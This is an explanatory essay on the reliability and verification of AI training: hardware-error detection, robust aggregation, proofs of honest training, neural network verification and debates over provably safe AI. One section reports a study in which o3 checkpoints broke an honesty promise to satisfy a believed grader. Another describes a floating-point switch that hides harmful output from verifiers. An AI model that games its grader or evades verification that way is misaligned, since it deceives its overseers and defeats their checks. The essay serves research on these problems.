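$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column sums of the product are 62 and 72, and they follow from the inputs alone. The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6, and

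$$4\cdot5+6\cdot7=62,\qquad 4\cdot6+6\cdot8=72.$$

The row sums follow in the same way. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, so the row sums of the product must be $1\cdot11+2\cdot15=41$ and $3\cdot11+4\cdot15=93$.

Suppose the GPU returns 45 instead of 43. The first column now adds up to 64 and the second row to 95, while the other two sums are right. The wrong entry must be where that column and row meet, and it must be 2 too large, so the program can correct it. Several wrong entries are harder to locate, and some combinations of errors cancel out. For example, adding 2 to both entries on one diagonal and subtracting 2 from both on the other leaves every sum unchanged.

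Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the ordinary method takes $n^3$ multiplications, and the two checks add $2n^2$, or about 0.05% more when $n=4{,}096$. The real slowdown is greater because the GPU also has to move data and add up the entries.

Rounding makes the sums less reliable. Near 100, BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so storing an entry can change it by up to 0.25. If a row contains 4,096 entries of about that size, their rounding errors typically add up to around 9. The sum then can't reveal a faulty entry that is wrong by 5, because an alarm threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms would miss it.

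AEGIS, a system by Lei and colleagues, computes checksums from the 32-bit sums that the GPU keeps while multiplying, before it rounds them to 16 bits. In tests with injected errors, these checksums reliably caught errors roughly 10,000 times smaller than 16-bit checksums could. The check can't catch errors in the final rounding or in storing the result, because those happen after the sums are read.

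AEGIS has another check for attention. When the model combines information from several positions, it gives them weights that add up to 1. As a result, the gradients entering one part of the backward pass must have the same total as those leaving it. Suppose the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 for the first position and 0.6 and 0.4 for the second, and the incoming gradients are 2 and 5. The outgoing ones are

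$$0.3\cdot2+0.6\cdot5=3.6,\qquad 0.7\cdot2+0.4\cdot5=3.4,$$

and both pairs add up to 7. An earlier mistake that stops the weights from adding up to 1 will normally break this equality too.

Checksums detect errors only in the operations they cover. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and could not detect the errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that those machines' faults lay outside the matrix units.

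### Repeating the work

Running everything twice and comparing the results catches any error that doesn't occur in both copies, but it takes up half the machines. Ma and colleagues suggest instead adding one extra replica that repeats the work of a different ordinary replica at each step. With 12 ordinary replicas, this needs one-twelfth more hardware and checks each replica every 12 steps. It would quickly expose a GPU that is wrong at every step but would probably miss one that is wrong once a week.

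To save memory, training software often discards results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. In a deterministic program, both versions must be identical, so AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of each and compares them. This check adds almost no overhead because the software already repeats the work, and it found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and related warnings found the other six. They found fewer partly because AEGIS applied them to only a sample of operations.

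If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the row with the largest discrepancy and recalculates it later, while the GPU is waiting for another pipeline stage. It reports a fault only if the two results are not bitwise identical. In total, AEGIS slowed production training by 0.86%. Other methods later found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in an operation that AEGIS does not cover.

Lei and colleagues observed that none of the faults they found occurred on every repetition. That may be partly because AEGIS confirms a fault by comparing two runs on the same GPU. If the GPU makes the same mistake both times, the bits match and AEGIS reports nothing. Comparing results from different machines avoids this problem.

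Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, makes such comparisons after engineers notice something suspicious:

1. It splits the cluster into two halves, loads the same checkpoint into both and gives them the same data.
2. Both halves repeat up to 100 steps. SDCHunter compares fingerprints of the data passing between pipeline stages. If the halves disagree and it is unclear which is right, a third group of machines repeats the work too.
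3. Engineers remove the suspicious group of machines, and training resumes from the last checkpoint known to be good.
4. Away from the main run, SDCHunter compares the removed machines with healthy ones layer by layer until it finds the faulty GPU.

The fingerprints slow training by less than 4%. SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time the paper was submitted, and it usually lets a run resume within an hour. It requires the original run to be deterministic. ByteDance found that determinism slowed training by less than 0.01%, which is surprisingly little given the slowdown from deterministic attention kernels in other studies.

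Google seems to take a similar approach. According to Zheng and colleagues, its Gemini reports describe the use of deterministic replay to isolate wrong computations but give few details. Lei and colleagues write that for Gemini 2.5, Google used numerical analysis to find suspicious cases and then reran them. Ma and colleagues report that Google also scanned standby machines for faults while training an earlier Gemini model.

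Meta's tool runs the same short, deterministic training job on each server separately and looks for any whose checkpoint differs from the rest. This is simple and doesn't tie up the whole cluster, but a small job may never produce the inputs that trigger a fault.

The vendor's health tests have the same weakness. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance reported that these tests caught about 70% of faulty machines, but in Lei and colleagues' study the tests caught only two of eight. Those eight had already passed a strict test before entering service, so machines with easily detected faults had been screened out. Restarting can also hide a fault temporarily. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

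| Defence | Reported cost | Known faulty GPUs it found | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's health tests | Hours per machine, out of service | 25% to 70% | Faults that need particular inputs |
| Watching the loss and gradient size | Almost none | 25% | Errors that leave both looking normal |
| AEGIS | 0.86% in production | 8 of 8 | Unchecked operations and repeated identical errors |
| SDCHunter | Under 4% | All | Starts only after someone is suspicious |
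| Running everything twice | Half the machines | Not measured | Errors that both copies share |

The perfect scores may overstate coverage, because engineers can measure it only on GPUs they already know to be faulty, and they found many of those with the systems they were testing. SDCHunter caught 91% of injected errors in a separate test.

AEGIS and SDCHunter work well together because AEGIS runs all the time and SDCHunter can examine faults that AEGIS can't confirm. Health tests are still worth running before a job starts, but passing them is weak evidence that a GPU is sound.

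### When a replica may send anything

A broken GPU can send any value, and so can a dishonest participant. Suppose four replicas report the gradients

$$1,\quad 1.2,\quad 0.9,\quad 10{,}000{,}000.$$

Their mean is about 2.5 million, which would wreck the model. Their median is 1.1, close to the three sensible values.

The SIFT computer could use voting because its processors all did the same task. Replicas train on different texts, so even healthy ones send different gradients, and a robust rule has to separate acceptable differences from faulty ones. Such a rule can discard useful information. If a rare word appears in only one of four replicas' texts, the gradients for a parameter tied to that word might be 0, 0, 0 and 8. The mean is 2, but the median is 0, so a model trained with the median learns nothing about the word from these texts.

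Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects one complete gradient instead. Suppose there are $n$ replicas and up to $f$ of them may be faulty. For each gradient, Krum adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then selects the gradient with the smallest total. The guarantee requires

$$n>2f+2,$$

and the healthy gradients must also vary little compared with the size of the true gradient.

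Four replicas are too few to tolerate even one fault, because $4$ is not greater than $2\cdot1+2$. With a fifth replica whose gradient is 1.05, Krum sums the squared distances from each value to its two nearest neighbours. For 1, these neighbours are 1.05 and 0.9, and the total is $0.05^2+0.1^2=0.0125$. This total is the smallest, so Krum selects 1. The total for 10,000,000 is about $2\times10^{14}$.

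Krum would tolerate up to four faulty replicas in Meta's 12-replica run, but it would discard the gradients from 11 replicas at every step. Variants that average several of the closest gradients discard fewer. All of these rules need each replica's gradient separately, whereas Meta's ring all-reduce passes on partial sums. They also can't detect an error that is small compared with the normal differences between replicas.

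### Why averaging doesn't help inside a replica

Robust averaging assumes that several participants estimate the same quantity, so it does not work inside a replica, where GPUs compute different parts of the result. In the earlier tensor-parallel example, one GPU computes 3 and another computes 8. The correct result is their sum, 11, and their median, 5.5, is not an estimate of it.

In pipeline parallelism, one stage's output is the next stage's input. If an early stage sends wrong values, every later stage in that replica works correctly on bad data. Krum might reject the replica's final gradient, but it couldn't identify the faulty machine.

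*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect wrong results in training runs where strangers contribute computers over the internet. It places a trusted verifier between each pair of stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the data that the workers in a stage normally send, and measures how far each new message is from that average.

The verifier sets its threshold from the spread of past distances. Suppose the middle half of them lie between 9 and 11, with a median of 10. A factor of 1.5 then gives a limit of $1.5\times(11-9)=3$, so the verifier flags anything at least 3 away from the median. SENTINEL adjusts this factor to keep false alarms rare. It bans a worker immediately for an extreme deviation and after five milder ones, but cancels a violation after 100 clean steps. When it flags a worker, it notifies the later verifiers so they don't flag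 honest workers for passing on bad data.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models of up to four billion parameters with up to 176 workers. SENTINEL reliably caught the most damaging attacks but sometimes missed weaker ones. They argue from a mathematical analysis that undetected attacks have little effect on training. Their guarantee assumes that the verifiers are trustworthy, that honest workers run the first and last stages, that fewer than half the workers in any other stage are malicious, and that training begins with a period when every worker is honest.

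SENTINEL does not duplicate the work, which makes it attractive for volunteer computing. It would be less useful in a data centre because many hardware errors are too small to stand out from normal variation. The exact comparisons in AEGIS and SDCHunter can detect a single wrong bit.

### Proving to an outsider that the run was honest

Someone outside the lab may want evidence that a model came from the declared code and data. The strongest evidence is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that a computation was correct, which the verifier can check without seeing the private data. Checking the proof also detects hardware errors, because a wrong result doesn't satisfy the equations that the certificate has to prove.

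Proving that each update was computed correctly takes too long for large models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model, proving one update of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 11 hours, whereas Meta's normal training step takes about 20 seconds.

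Fine-tuning is easier to verify because it can leave most of the model unchanged. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that proving a step takes 17 to 31 seconds and checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. Their method trains only a small set of added parameters. It also uses simpler arithmetic in place of floating-point and approximates some operations, so the guarantee covers this modified calculation.

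Liu and Sharma's alternative adds much less overhead but gives a weaker guarantee. Their system records fingerprints of the parameters, the optimizer state and the data for every step, and links the records so that changing one later breaks the chain. It then repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they followed the declared procedure. For a model with two billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

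The random checks are good at catching repeated cheating. If the system repeats 1% of steps and a trainer falsifies 500, the chance that the repeats miss all of them is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If the trainer falsifies only one step, they miss it 99% of the time. They would usually miss a single silent hardware error too.

The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate the program. A determined lab with full control of its machines might be able to, so this assumption is much less reliable than the mathematics behind a zero-knowledge proof.

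## What can be proved about the trained model's behaviour

A run can carry out its program perfectly and still produce a model that does things nobody wanted.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found an example in OpenAI's o3. They studied copies of the model saved during reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same, so developers can't tell from the scores which kind they have.

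The team trained two copies of the same saved model a little further, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke the promise.

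| Saved model | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Later in training, the model's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. The grader's influence also rose when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, while the model's choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. These copies of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a released product. But no bug caused the behaviour, and a proof that every update was correct would still have held for this run.

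To rule out such behaviour by proof, researchers would need a theorem about the trained model, with its parameters fixed. They have proved theorems of this kind for years, but mostly about much smaller networks that perform much simpler tasks.

### Solving a network exactly

Let $f$ be a trained network, $X$ a set of inputs and $\psi$ a property of the output. The claim to prove is

$$\psi(f(x))\quad\text{for every } x\in X.$$

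The most common property is local robustness. For an image classifier, $X$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ in each pixel, and $\psi$ is the condition that the classifier still gives the right answer. A verifier tries to prove the claim or find a counterexample.

Many of these networks consist of linear layers separated by ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. If we know which ReLUs receive positive numbers, the whole network reduces to a linear function, which an ordinary solver can check easily. But there can be too many combinations to check one by one. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have only 300 neurons each, yet they allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

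Most of these combinations can't occur for the inputs in question, and good solvers rule out huge numbers of them at once. Even so, every known exact method takes exponentially long in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) credits the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex with proving the problem NP-complete.

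### Bounding the output instead

It takes less computation to calculate a range that must contain the network's output. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it isn't, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those values.

Interval bound propagation does this one layer at a time. Suppose a layer computes $y=Wx+b$ and each input lies between a lower bound $l_x$ and an upper bound $u_x$. Then

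$$l_y=W^{+}l_x+W^{-}u_x+b,\qquad u_y=W^{+}u_x+W^{-}l_x+b,$$

where $W^{+}$ contains only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. The smallest output combines positive weights with the smallest inputs and negative weights with the largest. This takes little more work than running the network.

The weakness of intervals is that they ignore how values depend on one another. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Each result lies between 0 and 1. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, interval propagation gives

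$$-1\le \mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le 1,$$

although the difference is always 0. The method has forgotten that both neurons had the same input.

Linear bounds keep some of that information. Instead of enclosing the ReLU between two numbers, they enclose it between two straight lines in $x$. When $x$ lies between −1 and 1,

$$\lambda x\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\;\le\;\frac{x+1}{2}$$

for any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, using the upper line for one neuron and the lower line for the other gives

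$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\frac{x+1}{2}-\frac{x}{2}=\frac12.$$

By the same argument, the difference is at least $-\tfrac12$, so the range is half as wide as before. For a slope of $\lambda$, the limit is $\tfrac12+|\tfrac12-\lambda|$, so lines with a slope of 0 or 1 do no better than intervals. The method α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts parameters.

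To close the remaining gap, a verifier can split the problem into two cases. If $x\ge 0$, both neurons return $x$, and if $x<0$, both return 0. The difference is exactly 0 in both cases, which proves the result. This method, called branch and bound, calculates bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats. With enough time it always reaches an answer, but each split can double the number of cases.

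### Why depth makes bounds looser

A layer that turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$ gives $(2x_1,2x_2)$ when applied twice. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the results lie between −2 and 2, but interval propagation doubles the range at each layer and gives −4 to 4. After 20 such layers, the true limits are ±1,024, while those from interval propagation are ±1,048,576.

Linear bounds are exact for this example because they express every result in terms of the original inputs. But real networks have ReLUs between the layers. Where a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the two lines bounding its output leave a gap between them, and later layers can widen it.

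Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how losing information about dependencies affects a verifier's bounds. They split the calculation over two GPUs with tensor parallelism and used intervals for some hidden layers to avoid extra communication. This changed the lower bound by only 0.00000006 in a network with two layers, but by about 6 with four layers and about 790 with six. The bounds were still valid, but a bound that is off by hundreds will rarely prove anything useful. Dividing only the storage of the weights between the GPUs gave bounds that matched the single-GPU ones bit for bit, but saved less memory.

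The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods based on such ranges "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but adds that they work well in practice. Both claims seem right for the networks in the field's annual competition.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The organizers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

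| Networks | Parameters | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice satisfies set rules | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Certain pixel changes don't alter the answer | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 123 of 200 proved |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a region get the same label | 418 proved, 662 refuted |

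VGG16 was the largest network in the competition. Its 18 questions ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Llama 3 405B has almost 3,000 times as many parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If an input changes only slightly, most ReLUs stay on or stay off, and the verifier rarely has to split the problem into cases. Relusplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by rewriting it to have more ReLUs that could be either on or off.

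Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify for a different reason. Attention multiplies uncertain values by one another and passes the results through further curved functions, and the verifier has to enclose all of these operations between straight lines. The two vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their creators replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range.

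Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but there is reason for caution about this result. The benchmark's creators had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would probably have lost no points. The organizers also penalized ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

In the competition, "proved" usually means only that a large program finished and printed that answer, so relying on the result means trusting the verifier too. Even α,β-CROWN lost points for one answer on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A Lean proof can go to an independent checker, and the organizers' long-term goal is to require competitors to produce proofs that another program can check.

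Robustness also reduces accuracy. In one set of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, the best-certified network correctly classified 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. For 66.0%, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the correct answer. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of the verification questions were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

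Most of the competition's properties concern stability under small changes to the input, but some relate more directly to the network's task. Tools proved limits on how badly a network's plan for a power grid could break the grid's rules, and on the errors of networks that look up records in a database. They also proved stability properties for a network that controls a small quadrotor drone. In each case the engineers could write down what the network had to achieve.

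### When the deployed network rounds

Most of these proofs treat a network's values as exact real numbers. Jia and Rinard exploited this weakness in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity went further in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), misleading every verifier they tested with networks that detect the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly.

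The sum from the earlier discussion of rounding is enough to build such a switch. Let $A=100{,}000{,}000$, and suppose a network multiplies a harmful output by

$$s=1-\big((A+1)-A\big).$$

In exact arithmetic, $s$ is always 0, so a proof over the real numbers correctly shows that the harmful output never appears. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(A+1)-A$ comes out as 0, which makes $s$ equal to 1 and turns the harmful output on. If a different kernel runs the same parameters but calculates $(A-A)+1$, $s$ is 0 again and the harmful output stays off.

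Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a switch like this, so the attack matters mainly when somebody might have tampered with the model. Rounding also affects untampered networks whose outputs lie close to a limit. The competition's organizers had to choose one version of one program, running on a CPU, to decide whether a counterexample was real. They acknowledge that borderline cases could have different results on other software or hardware.

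One remedy is to prove bounds for the rounded values, which TorchLean's definition of 32-bit arithmetic makes possible in principle. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding what the deployed network computes is much harder than bounding the result under exact arithmetic, especially where the order of operations can vary. An auditor should therefore ask which kernels and number formats a behavioural proof covers, as with a proof about a training step.

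### What researchers can prove about language models

Existing results for language models cover parts of a model or limited sets of inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) describes a method that replaces the blocks of a language model with simpler extracted versions and bounds the error this causes. If no block magnifies the errors it receives, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each block. The project formalizes this theorem in Lean. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the bound applies to inputs like those the researchers recorded. They could not prove for every block that it does not magnify errors, so they assumed it. They explicitly do not claim a guarantee that covers every input to a real language model.

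*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that findings about what a component does on one input hold for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. The researchers examined attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. These components determine, for each word, which other words the model draws information from. When the researchers allowed every input number to vary by the same small amount, the bounds were too loose to distinguish two heads. They could tell the heads apart when they used regions shaped to fit sets of paraphrases. Work like this may eventually help prove what a mechanism inside a model does, but a proof about one head falls far short of showing that a model is honest.

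### Why nobody has written the specification

Local robustness is a desirable property for an image classifier, because a barely visible change to a photograph shouldn't make it label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Text has no equally simple rule. Changing "take two tablets" to "take ten tablets" alters one word and makes the advice dangerous, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact.

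The safeNLP benchmark is an attempt to deal with this. Some of its sentences ask a chatbot whether it is human. Each sentence has a set of generated rewordings, and a language model turns each rewording into 30 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. The points for each sentence are enclosed in the smallest box that fits them. The theorem is that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. That classifier could act as a filter in front of a larger chatbot.

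Each proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. A user may phrase the question so that its numbers fall outside every box, and a counterexample inside a box may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces. It is therefore hard to say what the 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples mean for actual conversations.

The output of a chatbot is even harder to specify. A classifier has a fixed list of answers, but most questions to a language model have many good answers and far more bad ones. A theorem that a model never deceives its users would need a definition of deception that accounts for jokes, fiction, honest mistakes, and statements that are literally true but misleading. It would also need to describe what the user already knows.

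Developers could define honesty as a high score from another model and try to prove that every answer gets one, but the theorem would be about that model's scores, including the mistaken ones. Højmark and colleagues found much the same problem in training. A grader is a specification that a computer can run, and a model can learn to satisfy it without doing what its designers intended.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. Part of the argument is that checking the meaning of its own output is NP-complete for a system, even in simplified forms of the problem. That seems a weak reason to give up, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and the best tool still settled 94% of the competition's main questions. The lack of an agreed definition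 of correct behaviour is a more serious obstacle, because a faster solver can't supply one.

### Proofs relative to a model of the world

Some researchers want to specify an AI system's effects instead of its words. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at any task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a general framework that needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

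A simple guarantee of this kind would be

$$\Pr_W(\text{harm}\mid a)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ that the system takes},$$

where $W$ is the world model and $\varepsilon$ a very small number. The probability is the one that $W$ gives. If $W$ leaves out a way for an action to cause harm, the theorem can be true and the action still dangerous.

In the verification competition's quadrotor example, the world model is another neural network, trained to approximate how a drone moves in two dimensions. The proof of stability covers that approximation. A real drone in gusty wind may behave differently, and engineers have to fly it to find out.

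Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that world models can't be good enough for the threats that matter most. He compares the proposals with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. NASA's engineers used a verification tool on this software to rule out failures caused by bugs in the code, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

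Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data about the body's starting state, and Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes by mapping about a millionth of a human brain.

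Dickson adds that users couldn't easily check such a proof even if it existed. Someone given a proof about a chatbot can't tell whether that chatbot is the one answering them. Only continuous inspection of the hardware and software could confirm this, and AI companies are unlikely to allow it.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is just as sceptical about biology, comparing the advance needed to a thousand years of progress. It supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

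### The replies

A reader of Dickson's essay objected that it attacks a more ambitious plan than its opponents proposed. The opponents' examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. The synthesizer could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. The objection is fair, but the narrower plan also guarantees less, because a list of known pathogens offers no protection against a new one.

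In the LessWrong comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that engineers can design systems with verification in mind, so they don't need a program that can verify every possible program, which critics often point out is impossible. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that engineers' higher-level models approximate it.

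Another commenter doubted that this theory would help much, arguing that a well-educated person who had never seen ice couldn't use the theory alone to work out how water freezes under pressure. Engineers connect the levels through measurements and approximations that each work for a single application. This seems right as an objection to proofs about the physical world. A world model for a bridge or a drone can be very good, but people need experiments to establish how good it is, even when they have a proof.

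Even when every part is software, proving that a system does its own job is much easier than proving that it harms nothing else. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, the programmer would need a theorem that describes that server, including the bug that nobody has found.

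Omohundro's forecast about proofs has held up well. In the same discussion, he reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Dickson expected major help from AI to arrive only with superintelligence, if at all. The AI-written proofs about Signal and xv6 show that this was too pessimistic for ordinary software. But Dickson's main argument was about modelling and data, and those proofs don't address it, because their specifications describe programs and processors, which people designed and documented.

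The two sides disagree less than it first appears. When a commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that an AGI itself would behave safely, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He wants software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. The commenter found this useful but incomplete, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge.

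Tegmark has suggested verifying a program derived from a neural network instead of the network itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic system analysed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He called this a toy example, and it works because addition has an exact definition. Tegmark also proposed a law against AGI without quantitative safety bounds, comparing it to the rules for new medicines, but a regulator would still have to decide what the bounds should cover.

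### A research programme changes direction

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million and describes the programme's aim, quantitative safety guarantees, as a neglected area of research. The original plan included a shared language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs. Other teams were to study how specifications could reflect social values.

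A separate part of the programme would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that this approach needs. The agency cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. It explained that the last four or five leading AI models had improved so quickly that many of the necessary abilities seemed likely to arrive anyway, and that it would probably have funded nobody (ARIA, 2025).

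In 2026 Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann. By then ARIA had chosen to expand its work on the language and tools, and it announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems that contain AI agents.

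The optimists can fairly say that AI progress made part of the programme unnecessary. But the new targets are the ones where critics always thought proof was realistic. ARIA hasn't abandoned world models and may return to harder physical problems later, but for now most of its new money goes to systems that people can specify.

### Proving less about the model and more about its surroundings

Many useful guarantees don't require a theorem about the model. Suppose an AI agent can act only by sending requests to a small program, the gate. Let $P$ be the set of permitted requests. The gate computes

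$$h(y)=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } y\in P,\\ \text{refuse} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so for any model $f$ and any input $x$, the result $h(f(x))$ is either a permitted request or a refusal. The proof doesn't mention the model's parameters. It holds for a model with two trillion of them, and for one that a hardware fault has damaged, as long as the gate itself runs correctly.

This guarantee is only as good as $P$. A rule that an agent may write files in one folder is easy to state and check, but a rule that it may send only harmless emails brings back the problem of specifying what "harmless" means. Permitted requests can also be harmful in combination. An agent that may read a customer's record and post on a public website can leak the record without breaking either rule, unless $P$ takes earlier requests into account. Engineers also have to prove that the agent can't bypass the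 gate, which means verifying the operating system and network settings around it.

Another option, which Omohundro recommends for AI systems that people don't trust, is to demand a proof with each output. The AI writes a program or designs a chip and supplies a proof that the result meets a given specification, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. Nobody has to know how the AI works or what its goals are. If a language model writes a new all-reduce, for example, the proof can cover every set of inputs, even though no theorem covers the model.

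This also removes much of the danger that Højmark and colleagues describe, at least for tasks with a precise specification. A model that optimises only for its score will search for gaps between what the grader accepts and what people want. When the grader is a sound proof checker and people have written the theorem, the remaining gaps are in the theorem. For example, a "compressor" could satisfy the zlib theorem by returning its input unchanged.
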